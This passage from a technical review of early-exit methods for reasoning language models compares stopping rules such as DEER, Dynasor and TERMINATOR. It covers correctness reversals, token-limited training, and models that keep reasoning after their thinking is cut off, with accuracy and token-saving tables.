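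Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's analysis of 6,000 traces suggests that some changes of course are a normal part of solving hard problems. They had Qwen3-8B rate how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work. About 80% of correct traces contained at least one substantial reversal, compared with 98% of wrong ones. Correct and wrong traces differed more clearly in how their reversals clustered. On AIME 2024, correct traces averaged 1.2 clusters of reversals, and wrong traces averaged 4.0. The first reversal also tended to come earlier in correct traces, after about 2,500 words instead of 3,500.

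These patterns were of little use for spotting failures early. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a filter that discards traces likely to fail. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of the AIME 2024 traces and 27% of the AIME 2025 ones, but accuracy among the rest was 73.5% and 64.5%, about the same as without the filter. After 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it slightly more.

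### Models trained under a token limit

Reinforcement learning usually has its own token limit, and a response that reaches it without an answer earns no reward. In November 2026, Zavidnyi and colleagues studied how this affects a model's later performance by training three small models on mathematics under tight limits and then testing them with much higher ones.

Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, scored 34.8 points higher on AIME than the original model when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were limited to 64,000. At the higher limit, the original model used an average of 27,000 tokens and the trained model used 5,000. The next table shows the change in accuracy relative to the original model at the highest limit tested, which was 16,000 or 64,000 tokens depending on the model and test.

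| Model | Training limit (tokens) | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | −30.2 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | −24.6 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | −24.8 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | −20.6 | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | −25.4 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | −13.1 | +4.0 | −4.2 |

Every model lost much more accuracy on AIME than on GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench. With the 8,000-token training limit, Qwen3.5-4B wrote 59% fewer tokens on GPQA Diamond and lost only 2.2 points, and it wrote 78% fewer on LiveCodeBench and lost only 1.0 point. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these two tasks often need less extended reasoning than AIME.

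The evidence is stronger for GPQA than for programming. All six trained models scored lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, four of them by 5 points or more. The comparison probably also overstates how well the trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B did relative to the original model, because the original had not finished 45% of its programming responses after 64,000 tokens. The AIME figures are averages of three training runs, and the others come from one run each.

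Training did more than teach the models to stop early. When the software removed the ending from Qwen3.5-4B's responses and added "Wait" up to four times, the version trained with 4,000 tokens did not improve on AIME at the highest limit, but it gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

Training on short examples did not in itself lower accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its own correct responses of about 4,000 tokens or fewer. Training on responses that had ended naturally raised AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit by 4.3 points. Accuracy fell by 38.4 points when the researchers instead trained the model on longer traces that they had cut at 4,096 tokens and followed with a forced answer, even though they kept only the traces whose forced answer was correct.

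## Comparisons across methods, models and subjects

Most results so far come from tests in which a method's inventors chose the models, the token limits and how to count tokens. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten early-exit methods on the same stored traces and counted every token each one generated. Most methods lost correct answers, and the only one that reliably kept them saved few tokens.

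### Ten methods on the same traces

The audit covers three methods that compare trial answers (Dynasor, Answer Convergence and PUMA) and four that score the model's readiness in other ways (DEER, EntroCut, CoDE-Stop and DTSR). An eighth, Statistical Early Exit, measures uncertainty in the trace every 256 tokens. The last two, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, are trained predictors that use the model's activations.

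The models are Gemma 4 E4B, gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and the distilled model R1-Qwen3-8B. Five of the eight test sets cover mathematics and science: AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro. LiveCodeBench covers programming, and TruthfulQA and HaluEval cover factuality. HaluEval has 4,507 questions with two possible answers each.

For each question, the model writes a full trace of up to 32,768 tokens. The software then replays the trace and generates one trial answer at each checkpoint, and all the methods that need a trial answer there use the same one. Where a method stops the trace, the model writes a separate final answer of up to 2,048 tokens. The method's token count is the total for the trace up to that point, the trial answers it used and the final answer.

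### The hindsight oracle and TITE

Nguyen and colleagues compare the methods with a hindsight oracle, which knows the right answer. They force an answer at each of 12 budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens, and for question $i$ the oracle picks the smallest budget that works:

$$b_i^{\star} = \min\{\, b \in \mathcal{B} : \text{the answer at budget } b \text{ is correct} \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of 12 budgets. The oracle fails only if all 12 answers are wrong, so it also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses is right half the time, but an oracle choosing between two independent guesses is right 75% of the time. Answers from the same trace are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the oracle still overstates what a perfect stopping rule could achieve.

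Other studies define the ideal stopping point without an answer key. Min and colleagues look for the first step at which the trial answer matches the model's own final answer, and *TERMINATOR* looks for the first place in the trace where the model derives that answer. Stopping at either point can save tokens but is not meant to correct a wrong answer, whereas the audit's oracle can do both.

To combine accuracy and cost in one score, the audit uses target-integrated token efficiency, or TITE. It sets 1,000 accuracy targets, evenly spaced between the accuracy without reasoning, $a_0$, and the oracle's accuracy, $a_H$:

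$$a(q) = a_0 + q\,(a_H - a_0), \qquad q = 0.001,\ 0.002,\ \ldots,\ 1$$

For each target, $C_m(q)$ is the smallest cost per question at which method $m$ reaches it, counting only correct answers that cost no more than that. $C_H(q)$ is the same figure for the oracle. TITE is the average ratio of the two:

$$\text{TITE} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{q} \min\left(1,\; \frac{C_H(q)}{C_m(q)}\right)$$

Suppose a model scores 40% without reasoning and the oracle scores 90%. At $q = 0.5$, the target is 65%. If the oracle reaches 65% using only answers of up to 1,000 tokens, and the method needs answers of up to 4,000, the ratio is 0.25. A target that the method never reaches counts as zero. If the method's overall accuracy is 80%, it misses every target above $q = 0.8$, so its TITE can't exceed 0.8.

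A method can have a high TITE and still lower accuracy considerably. In mathematics and science, the highest TITE on Gemma 4 E4B was 0.406, for a rule that combines the votes of DEER and EntroCut, but this rule lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 45.8%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the combination by its TITE, apparently on the same test sets, so its scores are probably inflated.

### Results by subject

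The table gives accuracy on gpt-oss-20b in percent, with TITE in brackets. The audit's programming test excludes the three methods that compare trial answers, because these methods would need a complete program at every checkpoint.

| Method | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 89.4 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 |
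| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 (0.191) | 51.4 (0.038) | 60.9 (0.060) |
| PUMA | 79.9 (0.278) | | 60.5 (0.110) |
| DEER | 77.3 (0.381) | 52.8 (0.074) | 59.4 (0.095) |
| EntroCut | 77.3 (0.380) | 47.8 (0.098) | 59.5 (0.096) |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1 (0.289) | | 60.9 (0.084) |
| Dynasor | 70.9 (0.286) | | 61.0 (0.068) |
| DTSR | 70.4 (0.281) | 46.4 (0.141) | 60.0 (0.086) |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1 (0.216) | 45.8 (0.104) | 60.2 (0.119) |
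| CoDE-Stop | 60.1 (0.254) | 42.4 (0.073) | 59.3 (0.101) |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0 (0.089) | 41.0 (0.051) | 54.9 (0.036) |

In mathematics and science, DEER and EntroCut had twice the TITE of Statistical Early Exit but lost 5 points of accuracy. PUMA lost 2.5 points. No method was best on every model, and DEER's losses varied widely between models. The next table gives accuracy with full reasoning and with DEER.

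| Model | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4 → 57.3 | 41.5 → 41.3 | 55.9 → 55.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 → 77.3 | 51.0 → 52.8 | 61.1 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 → 68.6 | 42.4 → 37.0 | 56.9 → 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 → 74.0 | 53.0 → 44.5 | 63.5 → 58.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6 → 72.7 | 38.2 → 36.5 | 54.0 → 56.5 |

On programming, DEER roughly kept its accuracy on Gemma 4 E4B and gained 1.8 points on gpt-oss-20b, or about 19 problems in a single run. Its TITE on gpt-oss-20b was only 0.074, far from the oracle's efficiency. No method's TITE on programming reached 0.15 on four of the five models, while most methods were near 0.3 on the fifth, Gemma 4 E4B.

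Reasoning helps less on factual questions, where full reasoning scored only 3 to 8 points higher than no reasoning, depending on the model. On both Qwen3.5 models, seven of the ten methods scored lower than no reasoning. With DEER, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5%, compared with 52.4% without reasoning, and used more tokens. Perhaps a half-finished trace includes objections to a correct first answer but not their resolution. For questions like these, skipping the reasoning may use fewer tokens and carry less risk of lowering accuracy than trying to stop it at the right moment.

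### How much a perfect rule could gain

Guan and colleagues provide a reference that depends less on luck, because they sampled 16 answers at each cut and used the average. They asked how many thinking tokens three kinds of oracle would need to match full reasoning, which scored 72.3% in their tests:

- An oracle that chooses between full thinking and none for each question needs up to 71.4% of the tokens.
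- With a separate token limit for each question, the share falls to 35.0%.
- If the oracle can stop every trace at a different point, 14.2% is enough.

With more tokens, these oracles reach about 73%, 76% and 81%. Much of the possible saving therefore comes from knowing how much reasoning a question needs, and some depends on how a particular trace unfolds. The researchers tested a modified version of ThinkBrake as an example of early exit, and it fell short of the third oracle.

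The possible gain also depends on the subject. The best cut was more accurate than the full trace by 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on LiveCodeBench and 17.0 on GPQA Diamond. These figures are probably too high, but if the ranking is right, programming is among the subjects where a good stopping rule could help most. The audit's methods are inefficient there, however.

### Correctness reversals

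A correctness reversal occurs when stopping earlier gives the right answer and stopping later gives a wrong one. The audit first looked for reversals among the answers of the methods themselves. Whenever one method gave a correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers of methods that stopped later on the same trace and calculated the share that were wrong:

| Model | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
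|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.63% | 5.22% | 19.46% | 8.60% | 12.48% | 3.13% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83% | 3.62% | 13.33% | 9.66% | 10.05% | 6.57% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.97% | 2.94% | 6.10% | 9.26% | 16.87% | 6.80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.99% | 3.74% | 5.95% | 8.28% | 12.96% | 4.97% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 1.40% | 1.57% | 17.34% | 17.90% | 13.11% | 20.59% |

These rates include sampling noise. If a model has the same 90% chance of answering a question correctly wherever it stops reasoning, then 10% of the answers that follow a correct one will be wrong, even though the extra reasoning did not lower its accuracy.

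To separate reversals from noise, Nguyen and colleagues picked random exit points in stored traces and sampled eight answers at each. For a trace with $K$ exit points, they averaged the drops in accuracy over all pairs of an earlier point $a$ and a later point $b$:

$$A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b} \max(\hat p_a - \hat p_b,\; 0)$$

Here $\hat p_a$ is the share of the eight answers at exit point $a$ that are correct. Suppose a trace has three exit points, with six, eight and five correct answers. Accuracy drops by 12.5 percentage points from the first exit point to the third and by 37.5 from the second to the third, so $A$ is 50 / 3, or 16.7 percentage points.

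Some drops would occur by chance even if reasoning never hurt. The researchers therefore fitted the closest sequence of probabilities that never falls, which in this example is 75%, 81% and 81%. They simulated new answers from such sequences, measured the resulting drops, and subtracted them from the observed drops. The remaining drop averaged 1.17 points and was largest for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, at 3.56 points.

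So some reversals are real, but the average effect is much smaller than the first table suggests. The highest rate in that table, 20.59%, is the hardest to interpret because it comes from HaluEval, where each question has only two possible answers, and the test with random exit points did not include HaluEval.

On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first identifies both A and B as correct. Its reasoning then raises a possible exception for trade secrets, becomes less certain about A, and eventually selects only B. The model's accuracy does not recover at any later exit point.

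Caldarella and colleagues report much larger effects. They stopped each trace at the first step where the forced answer was correct. On GPQA, this gave Qwen3 a score of 77.9%, compared with 55.8% for full traces, and on AIME 2025 it gave 91.7% instead of 58.3%. However, the average GPQA trace had 126 steps, which gives the model many chances to guess the correct option out of four. Luck matters much less on AIME, but all of Qwen3's AIME scores in the paper are multiples of one-twelfth, so they may rest on as few as 12 problems. The gain would then be four problems.

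Their main experiments used models that reason about images. Reversals occurred on 24% of the solved free-form questions and 11% of the solved multiple-choice ones. This is evidence against lucky guesses as the main cause, because guessing should produce more reversals on multiple-choice questions, although the free-form questions may also have been harder. A language model classified most of the errors as faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and few as mistakes in calculation.

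Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops when the answer has stayed the same for five steps. It cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the share of questions on which the model reached the right answer and then ended with a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A trace can go from a right answer to a wrong one and later recover, but it can't recover if the rule stops it while the answer is wrong.

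### How the stopping rules fail

Nguyen and colleagues sort failed exits into three types. An exit can come too early, before the model has a reliable answer. It can come after a collapse, when the model has permanently lost a correct answer. Or the trace can be noisy, meaning the forced answer switches between right and wrong at least ten times within 32 consecutive exit points. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and the number of noisy traces changes smoothly as the threshold varies.

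On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, premature stops were the most common failure for most methods, especially TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. DEER, EntroCut and Answer Convergence had a smaller share of premature stops. Collapses and noisy traces were less frequent, but methods often failed when they occurred.

The researchers also read 40 traces with help from GPT-6 Astra. In 8 of the 12 premature stops, the correct result first appeared in the text close to the point they examined, which suggests that the exit interrupted useful work. The other failures had less to do with what the model wrote. In the noisy traces, 23 of 56 changes between right and wrong left the written answer unchanged. In 14 collapses, the model visibly gave up its earlier answer four times and kept it seven times, and three cases were unclear. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore come from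 forcing an answer at an awkward point. This also limits how well a rule based on the trace's text can detect such changes, because the written answer may stay the same while the forced answer changes.

### Trained predictors and trained models

In the audit, the two trained predictors did worse than most of the training-free methods. With TERMINATOR, R1-Qwen3-8B's score in mathematics and science fell from 76.6% to 28.6%, barely above the 26.9% it scored with no reasoning. With Thought Calibration, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.8%, well below the 46.9% it scored with no reasoning.

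TERMINATOR did much better in its developers' own tests. *TERMINATOR* (March 2026) describes a one-layer network that reads the model's activations and predicts after every token whether the final answer has appeared. It ends the trace when most of the last ten predictions are positive. On two Qwen3 and two Ministral models, it shortened traces by 14–55% on average across four test sets. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, none of the other methods, which included DEER, Dynasor and Thought Calibration, achieved both higher accuracy and shorter traces. On MATH-500, TERMINATOR reduced Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

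The two studies used different training data. The developers trained each predictor on mathematics, programming and science, with about 80,000 usable traces for Qwen3-8B, and used a language model to locate the first derivation of the final answer in each trace. Nguyen and colleagues used only mathematics problems and a simpler method to find the exit point. Narrower training should lower scores mainly in other subjects, but it does not explain the collapse on R1-Qwen3-8B. If that model's mathematics scores had matched those with full reasoning, its average over the five test sets would have been above 36% even with no correct answers in science.

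It is also surprising that the retrained TERMINATOR stopped too early in the audit. When the developers trained the original on a single subject and tested it on others, it tended to stop too late. A version trained on programming, for example, kept 96% of the trace on GPQA. The retrained version may therefore differ importantly from the original, so its results are weak evidence against trained predictors in general. They do show that such a predictor can fail badly on a new model, and each new model needs its own predictor.

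Another option is to retrain the reasoning model itself. In January 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced dynamic outlier truncation (DOT) in *Anti-Length Shift*. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 32 times. If all 32 answers are correct, DOT cuts off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the average and grades it again. If the cut removes the answer, the response loses its reward, so the model learns to avoid very long responses on questions it can already solve. DOT cuts fewer than 0.5% of responses.

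Wu and colleagues compare DOT with training-free methods on the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AIME 2024, they list DOT at 62.6% accuracy with 4,903 tokens and DEER at 49.2% with 9,839. The original model scored 55.1% in their tests, so DEER appears to lower accuracy by about 6 points.

This comparison is probably unfair to DEER. Its scores of 49.2% on AIME 2024 and 89.8% on MATH-500 exactly match those that Yang and colleagues published for the same model, which suggests that Wu and colleagues copied them instead of running DEER. In Yang and colleagues' tests, full reasoning scored only 41.7% on AIME 2024. DOT and DEER each gained 7.5 points over their own baselines on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, DOT gained 2.1 points and DEER 2.4.

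The difference in length is more convincing. Relative to their own baselines, DOT shortened responses by 63% on AIME 2024 and 68% on MATH-500, while DEER shortened them by 29% and 45%. After training with DOT on mathematics alone, the 7-billion-parameter model also wrote 38% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and its score rose from 31.8% to 34.8%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning in general. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the cut, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 51.5% while its responses shrank from 15,498 tokens to 6,879. Training with the cut brought accuracy to 52.2% and response length to 5,151 tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 32 high-end GPUs about ten days. The gains were smaller on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where one version kept accuracy on AIME 2024 about level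 with 38% fewer tokens and another gained 0.7 points with 20% fewer.

### Why studies disagree about DEER

DEER looks much safer in the consensus study by Mo and colleagues than in the audit. It lost 0.33 points in the consensus study while saving 28.2% of the tokens, but it lost between 3.1 and 11.6 points in mathematics and science in the audit.

The confidence threshold probably explains much of this gap. The small loss came from a strict threshold, chosen from a range of settings. At 0.95, DEER lost 5.9 points in the consensus study and an average of 6.4 points over the five models in the audit. The two studies therefore nearly agree at the same threshold, although their models and test sets differ. Replaying the audit's stored traces with stricter thresholds would take little compute, but Nguyen and colleagues report only one setting.

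Results also depend on the model. The audit's largest losses were on the two Qwen3.5 models, and the related Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For Qwen3, DEER's code additionally requires the model to write the end-of-thinking token itself, but the audit's settings do not list this condition. The audit also found signs that Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning after many forced exits, which may have affected its answers.

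Three adaptations may have made DEER less reliable in the audit:

- It checked for an exit at "but" as well as "Wait", so the model had more chances to stop by mistake.
- Trial answers ended after 20 tokens. If the model begins with a stock phrase or restates the problem, the score may reflect how predictable the opening is rather than how sure the model is of its answer.
- For programming, the audit allowed 100 tokens and multiplied the threshold by 0.99, which lowers it to about 0.94, whereas DEER's developers had raised it to 0.97.

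The audit also adapted other methods. It placed DTSR's request for a rating in the middle of the trace, which its developers had already found less accurate, and let the method stop at a rating of 80 instead of 100. It set PUMA's confidence threshold at 0.90, compared with 0.98 in Min and colleagues' own tests. The audit is therefore a better guide to how these methods perform with one fixed configuration than to the best they can do. A user who tunes the threshold for each model could probably lose fewer correct answers, but would need a set of questions with known answers.

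## What the model does after its thinking is cut off

Early exit works only if the model stops reasoning when the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. Some models keep calculating and re-checking in the space meant for the answer, and may then write a second end-of-thinking token before they answer.

The inserted token can't force the model to stop reasoning. The software treats it as the boundary between trace and answer, but the model processes it as one more token and still bases the next token on all the preceding text. When the model produces the token itself, the trace has normally reached a conclusion, but a forced exit may cut the trace off partway through a calculation. The same network writes both the trace and the answer, so it can reason in either. In an example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B leaves its trace empty on an AIME problem and then writes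 "wait" in the visible answer.

### How often the reasoning resumes

Zhu and colleagues had seen models reason after an almost empty trace. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied cuts in the middle of a trace. They ran DEER and Dynasor on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Wherever either method stopped the reasoning, they inserted the end-of-thinking token and let the model write a full answer. The table gives the share of answers that contained a second end-of-thinking token, averaged over the five test sets.

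| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two models with 14 billion parameters differ by a factor of ten or more, so size alone can't explain the pattern, and training probably matters too. The averages give AIME's 30 problems as much weight as GSM8K's 1,319, although second tokens are rarer on GSM8K. When every question counts equally, the figure for QwQ-32B with DEER is 19%.

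The model never wrote a second token when it had ended its trace by itself. After a forced exit, it wrote one more often when the exit removed more of the trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the rate was low when the exit removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths. A plain token limit can have the same effect. In the DEER runs, the same model wrote a second token after an average of 13.4% of the traces that reached the thinking limit.

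Models also resumed thinking more often when their trial answer was wrong. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B wrote a second token after 77% of the exits where DEER's trial answer was wrong. Koh and colleagues' counts imply a rate of about 35% where it was right.

Counting second tokens misses some continued reasoning. With DEER, 70 of Qwen3-14B's answers contained "Wait", but only 27 of those had a second token. Another 14 reached the token limit and might otherwise have produced one. The 1.3% in the table is therefore probably too low, although all 70 answers make up only 3.4% of the total.

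### Evidence that the extra text is reasoning

One MATH-500 problem is to add up the proper divisors of 284, then add up the proper divisors of that sum. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B normally writes a trace of 2,116 tokens and an answer of 371. DEER stops the trace at 1,090 tokens, just after the model has calculated the correct result, 284. The model then begins its answer with "Wait a second", writes that 220 and 284 are amicable numbers, repeats both calculations, states the result, writes a second end-of-thinking token and explains the solution again. This answer is 760 tokens long, so DEER shortens the trace by 48% but the whole output by only 26%.

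The same pattern appears across the affected answers. For this model with DEER, the median number of "Wait"s before the second token was 22 on AIME and two or three on the other test sets. After the second token, the median was zero on every set. On AIME, where only eight answers were affected, the median length of the text was 4,674 tokens before the second token and 463 after it.

Koh and colleagues also compared 168 affected answers with the same model's uninterrupted output. The length of the text before the second token correlated with the number of thinking tokens the exit had removed (0.67), and the length of the text after it correlated with the length of the normal answer (0.71). The model therefore seems to finish its trace first and then write its usual answer. Difficulty may explain some of this correlation, because the 168 answers come from test sets ranging from grade-school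 problems to AIME, and harder problems make every part of the output longer.

The format of the text is further evidence of this. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ends a MATH-500 trace by itself, it usually boxes its result immediately beforehand. None of the affected answers had a boxed result before the inserted token, but 93% had one immediately before the second such token.

### The effect on the saving

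A method that looks efficient when researchers count only the trace can save very few tokens overall. The next table is calculated from the average trace and answer lengths that Koh and colleagues report. It leaves out the tokens used for trial answers, and counting them would lower the savings further.

| Model | DEER: trace only | DEER: trace and answer | Dynasor: trace only | Dynasor: trace and answer |
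|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26% | 19% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32% | 26% | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22% | 4% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 9% | 57% | 25% |

On QwQ-32B, DEER removed 2,161 tokens from the average trace, but the average answer grew by 1,646.

Continued reasoning that ends in a second token does not explain all of the growth in answer length. With Dynasor, Qwen3-14B's answers more than doubled, from 822 tokens to 1,786, although only 2.8% contained a second token. A model with a short trace may show more of its working in the answer. The test setup also gave the answer a separate token limit from the trace, so some answers ran longer than they could have in the original methods. The true savings may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

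### Raising attention to the inserted token

Koh and colleagues suspected that models continue reasoning because they pay too little attention to the inserted token. At every layer, a model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights. The researchers added a constant $\alpha$ to the score of the inserted token while the model wrote its answer:

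$$\tilde s_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha \qquad \text{for all } i > I$$

Here $I$ is the position of the inserted token, $i$ is a position in the answer, and $s_{i,I}$ is the original score. The other scores stay the same. Adding 4 multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token by $e^4$, or about 55, so a weight of 0.1% would rise to about 5%. The two answers in each pair, one with the constant and one without, started from the same stored trace.

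For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, setting $\alpha$ to 4 reduced the share of answers with a second token from 16.3% to 3.8%. Average answer length fell from 1,252 tokens to 667, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Adding the constant to the start-of-thinking token, or to a token ten positions before the exit, gave no clear reduction, so the effect depends on which token receives the extra attention.

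Attention is probably only part of the cause. Subtracting 4 lengthened the answers to 1,658 tokens, as expected, but made second tokens slightly rarer (13.3%). On QwQ-32B with DEER, an $\alpha$ of 2 lowered the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model wrote a second token in 60.3% of its answers even when its trace was empty, so Koh and colleagues suggest that it learned the pattern in training.

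R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy rose overall but fell for one group of answers. The table gives accuracy without and with the extra attention, separately for answers that had a second token before the change and those that did not.

| Test set | With a second token | Accuracy | Without one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9 → 79.8 | 401 | 86.3 → 89.5 |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1 → 68.2 | 1,275 | 91.5 → 93.7 |
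| GPQA Diamond | 18 | 77.8 → 72.2 | 180 | 50.6 → 52.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100 → 100 | 31 | 80.6 → 83.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 22 | 50.0 → 54.5 |

On MATH-500, the first group lost 12 correct answers and the second gained 13. The losses suggest that some of the continued reasoning was useful. In one problem, the model has to find the smallest value of a sum of distances. When it continued reasoning, it reached the correct answer, 70√2, after 4,379 tokens. With extra attention on the inserted token, it incorrectly answered 10√65 after 677 tokens.

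The grouping probably exaggerates the contrast. The first group contains only answers in which the model reached a second token, so it excludes those that looped until the token limit. These fall into the second group, where almost any change might fix a few of them. In one case, the model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without giving an answer, but with the extra attention it gave the correct angle in 24 tokens.

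Some of the accuracy of early-exit methods may therefore come from cases where the model kept reasoning after the exit. QwQ-32B scored 84.2% with Dynasor, compared with 83.1% with full reasoning, even though its traces were 57% shorter. When the extra attention suppressed some of the continued reasoning, the score fell to 80.3%.

Research on hybrid models, which have a thinking and a non-thinking mode, also suggests that reasoning inside the answer can raise accuracy. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) steered three models towards their thinking mode while they answered in non-thinking mode. On 120 competition problems, this closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes and made reasoning words more frequent. They also found that training in non-thinking mode moves a model's activations in the same direction. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026)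 also concludes that training can shift the boundary between the modes. But less reasoning in the answer doesn't have to lower accuracy if a model learns to answer directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the two modes within the network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced reflection words on Qwen3-4B from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer and raised non-thinking accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%.

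### Simpler ways to end the reasoning

Changing attention scores requires modified serving software. Koh and colleagues also tried changes that need only ordinary text or logits, using the same DEER traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

| Change | Accuracy | Answers with a second token | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| Block the second token | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |
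| Insert two end-of-thinking tokens | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| Announce the final answer before the token | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| Open a box for the answer after the token | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |

Blocking the second token made the answers longer and less accurate. The model kept reasoning but could no longer mark where it had finished.

A sentence announcing the final answer worked much better. By the same calculation as before, it raises DEER's saving on this model from 4% to 21%. Opening an answer box saves even more, but the software must be given the answer format, and the user often gets a result with no explanation. These results come from one model and one exit method, so the accuracy differences of about a point may be due to chance.

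### Signs of continuation in newer models

In their November 2026 audit, Nguyen and colleagues searched the text after each forced exit for a thinking marker that reappeared or a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually". For exits near the start of the trace, they found at least one of these signs in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers, about 20% of Gemma 4 E4B's and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's.

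Gemma's rate fell towards zero for later exits. Qwen3.5-4B's rate stayed substantial through much of the trace and rose again near the end, so exiting later does not reliably solve the problem.

Most of the signs were words alone, so the measured rates may be too high or too low. "Actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation, and "wait" can appear in a word problem about waiting times. A model can also correct itself without using any of the listed words, as in Yu and colleagues' example about apples. The near-zero rate for gpt-oss-20b may therefore mean that it stops reasoning when cut off, or that it re-checks its work in other words. A reappearing thinking marker is stronger evidence, but it misses models that continue without one.

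### Whether the remaining trace supports the answer

An early exit can also leave a correct answer without enough reasoning to support it. This may be common, because models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the trace on 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping soon after the last change would keep the answer but could remove much of the explanation.

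Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate from 10 to 100 how well the part of the trace before the exit supported the final answer. The table gives average scores for correct answers, with full reasoning and with DEER.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2 → 66.3 | 88.4 → 82.8 | 89.4 → 79.1 | 88.8 → 79.0 |
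| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9 → 90.3 | 90.2 → 83.7 | 95.8 → 85.1 | 90.8 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2 → 87.7 | 93.8 → 86.6 | 93.1 → 85.6 | 93.7 → 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 → 70.6 | 66.8 → 62.9 | 89.1 → 83.2 | 87.2 → 63.7 |

The same comparison also covered EntroCut, DTSR and TERMINATOR. Across the four methods, four models and four test sets, early exit lowered the average score for correct answers in 63 of 64 cases. The exception was TERMINATOR on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 2.8 points higher. TERMINATOR, which is a trained predictor, also had the largest losses, up to 73 points. The three training-free methods lowered the score in all 48 of their cases.

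A model can stop reasoning when its thinking is cut off and still give a poorly supported answer. The audit found almost no signs that gpt-oss-20b continued reasoning after the cutoff, yet DEER lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond by 18.9 points.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 64 comparisons reuse the same models and test sets, so they are not independent. The models may also have answered different questions correctly with full reasoning than with early exit. On multiple-choice tests, the correct answers after an early exit probably include more lucky guesses, which no trace could justify.

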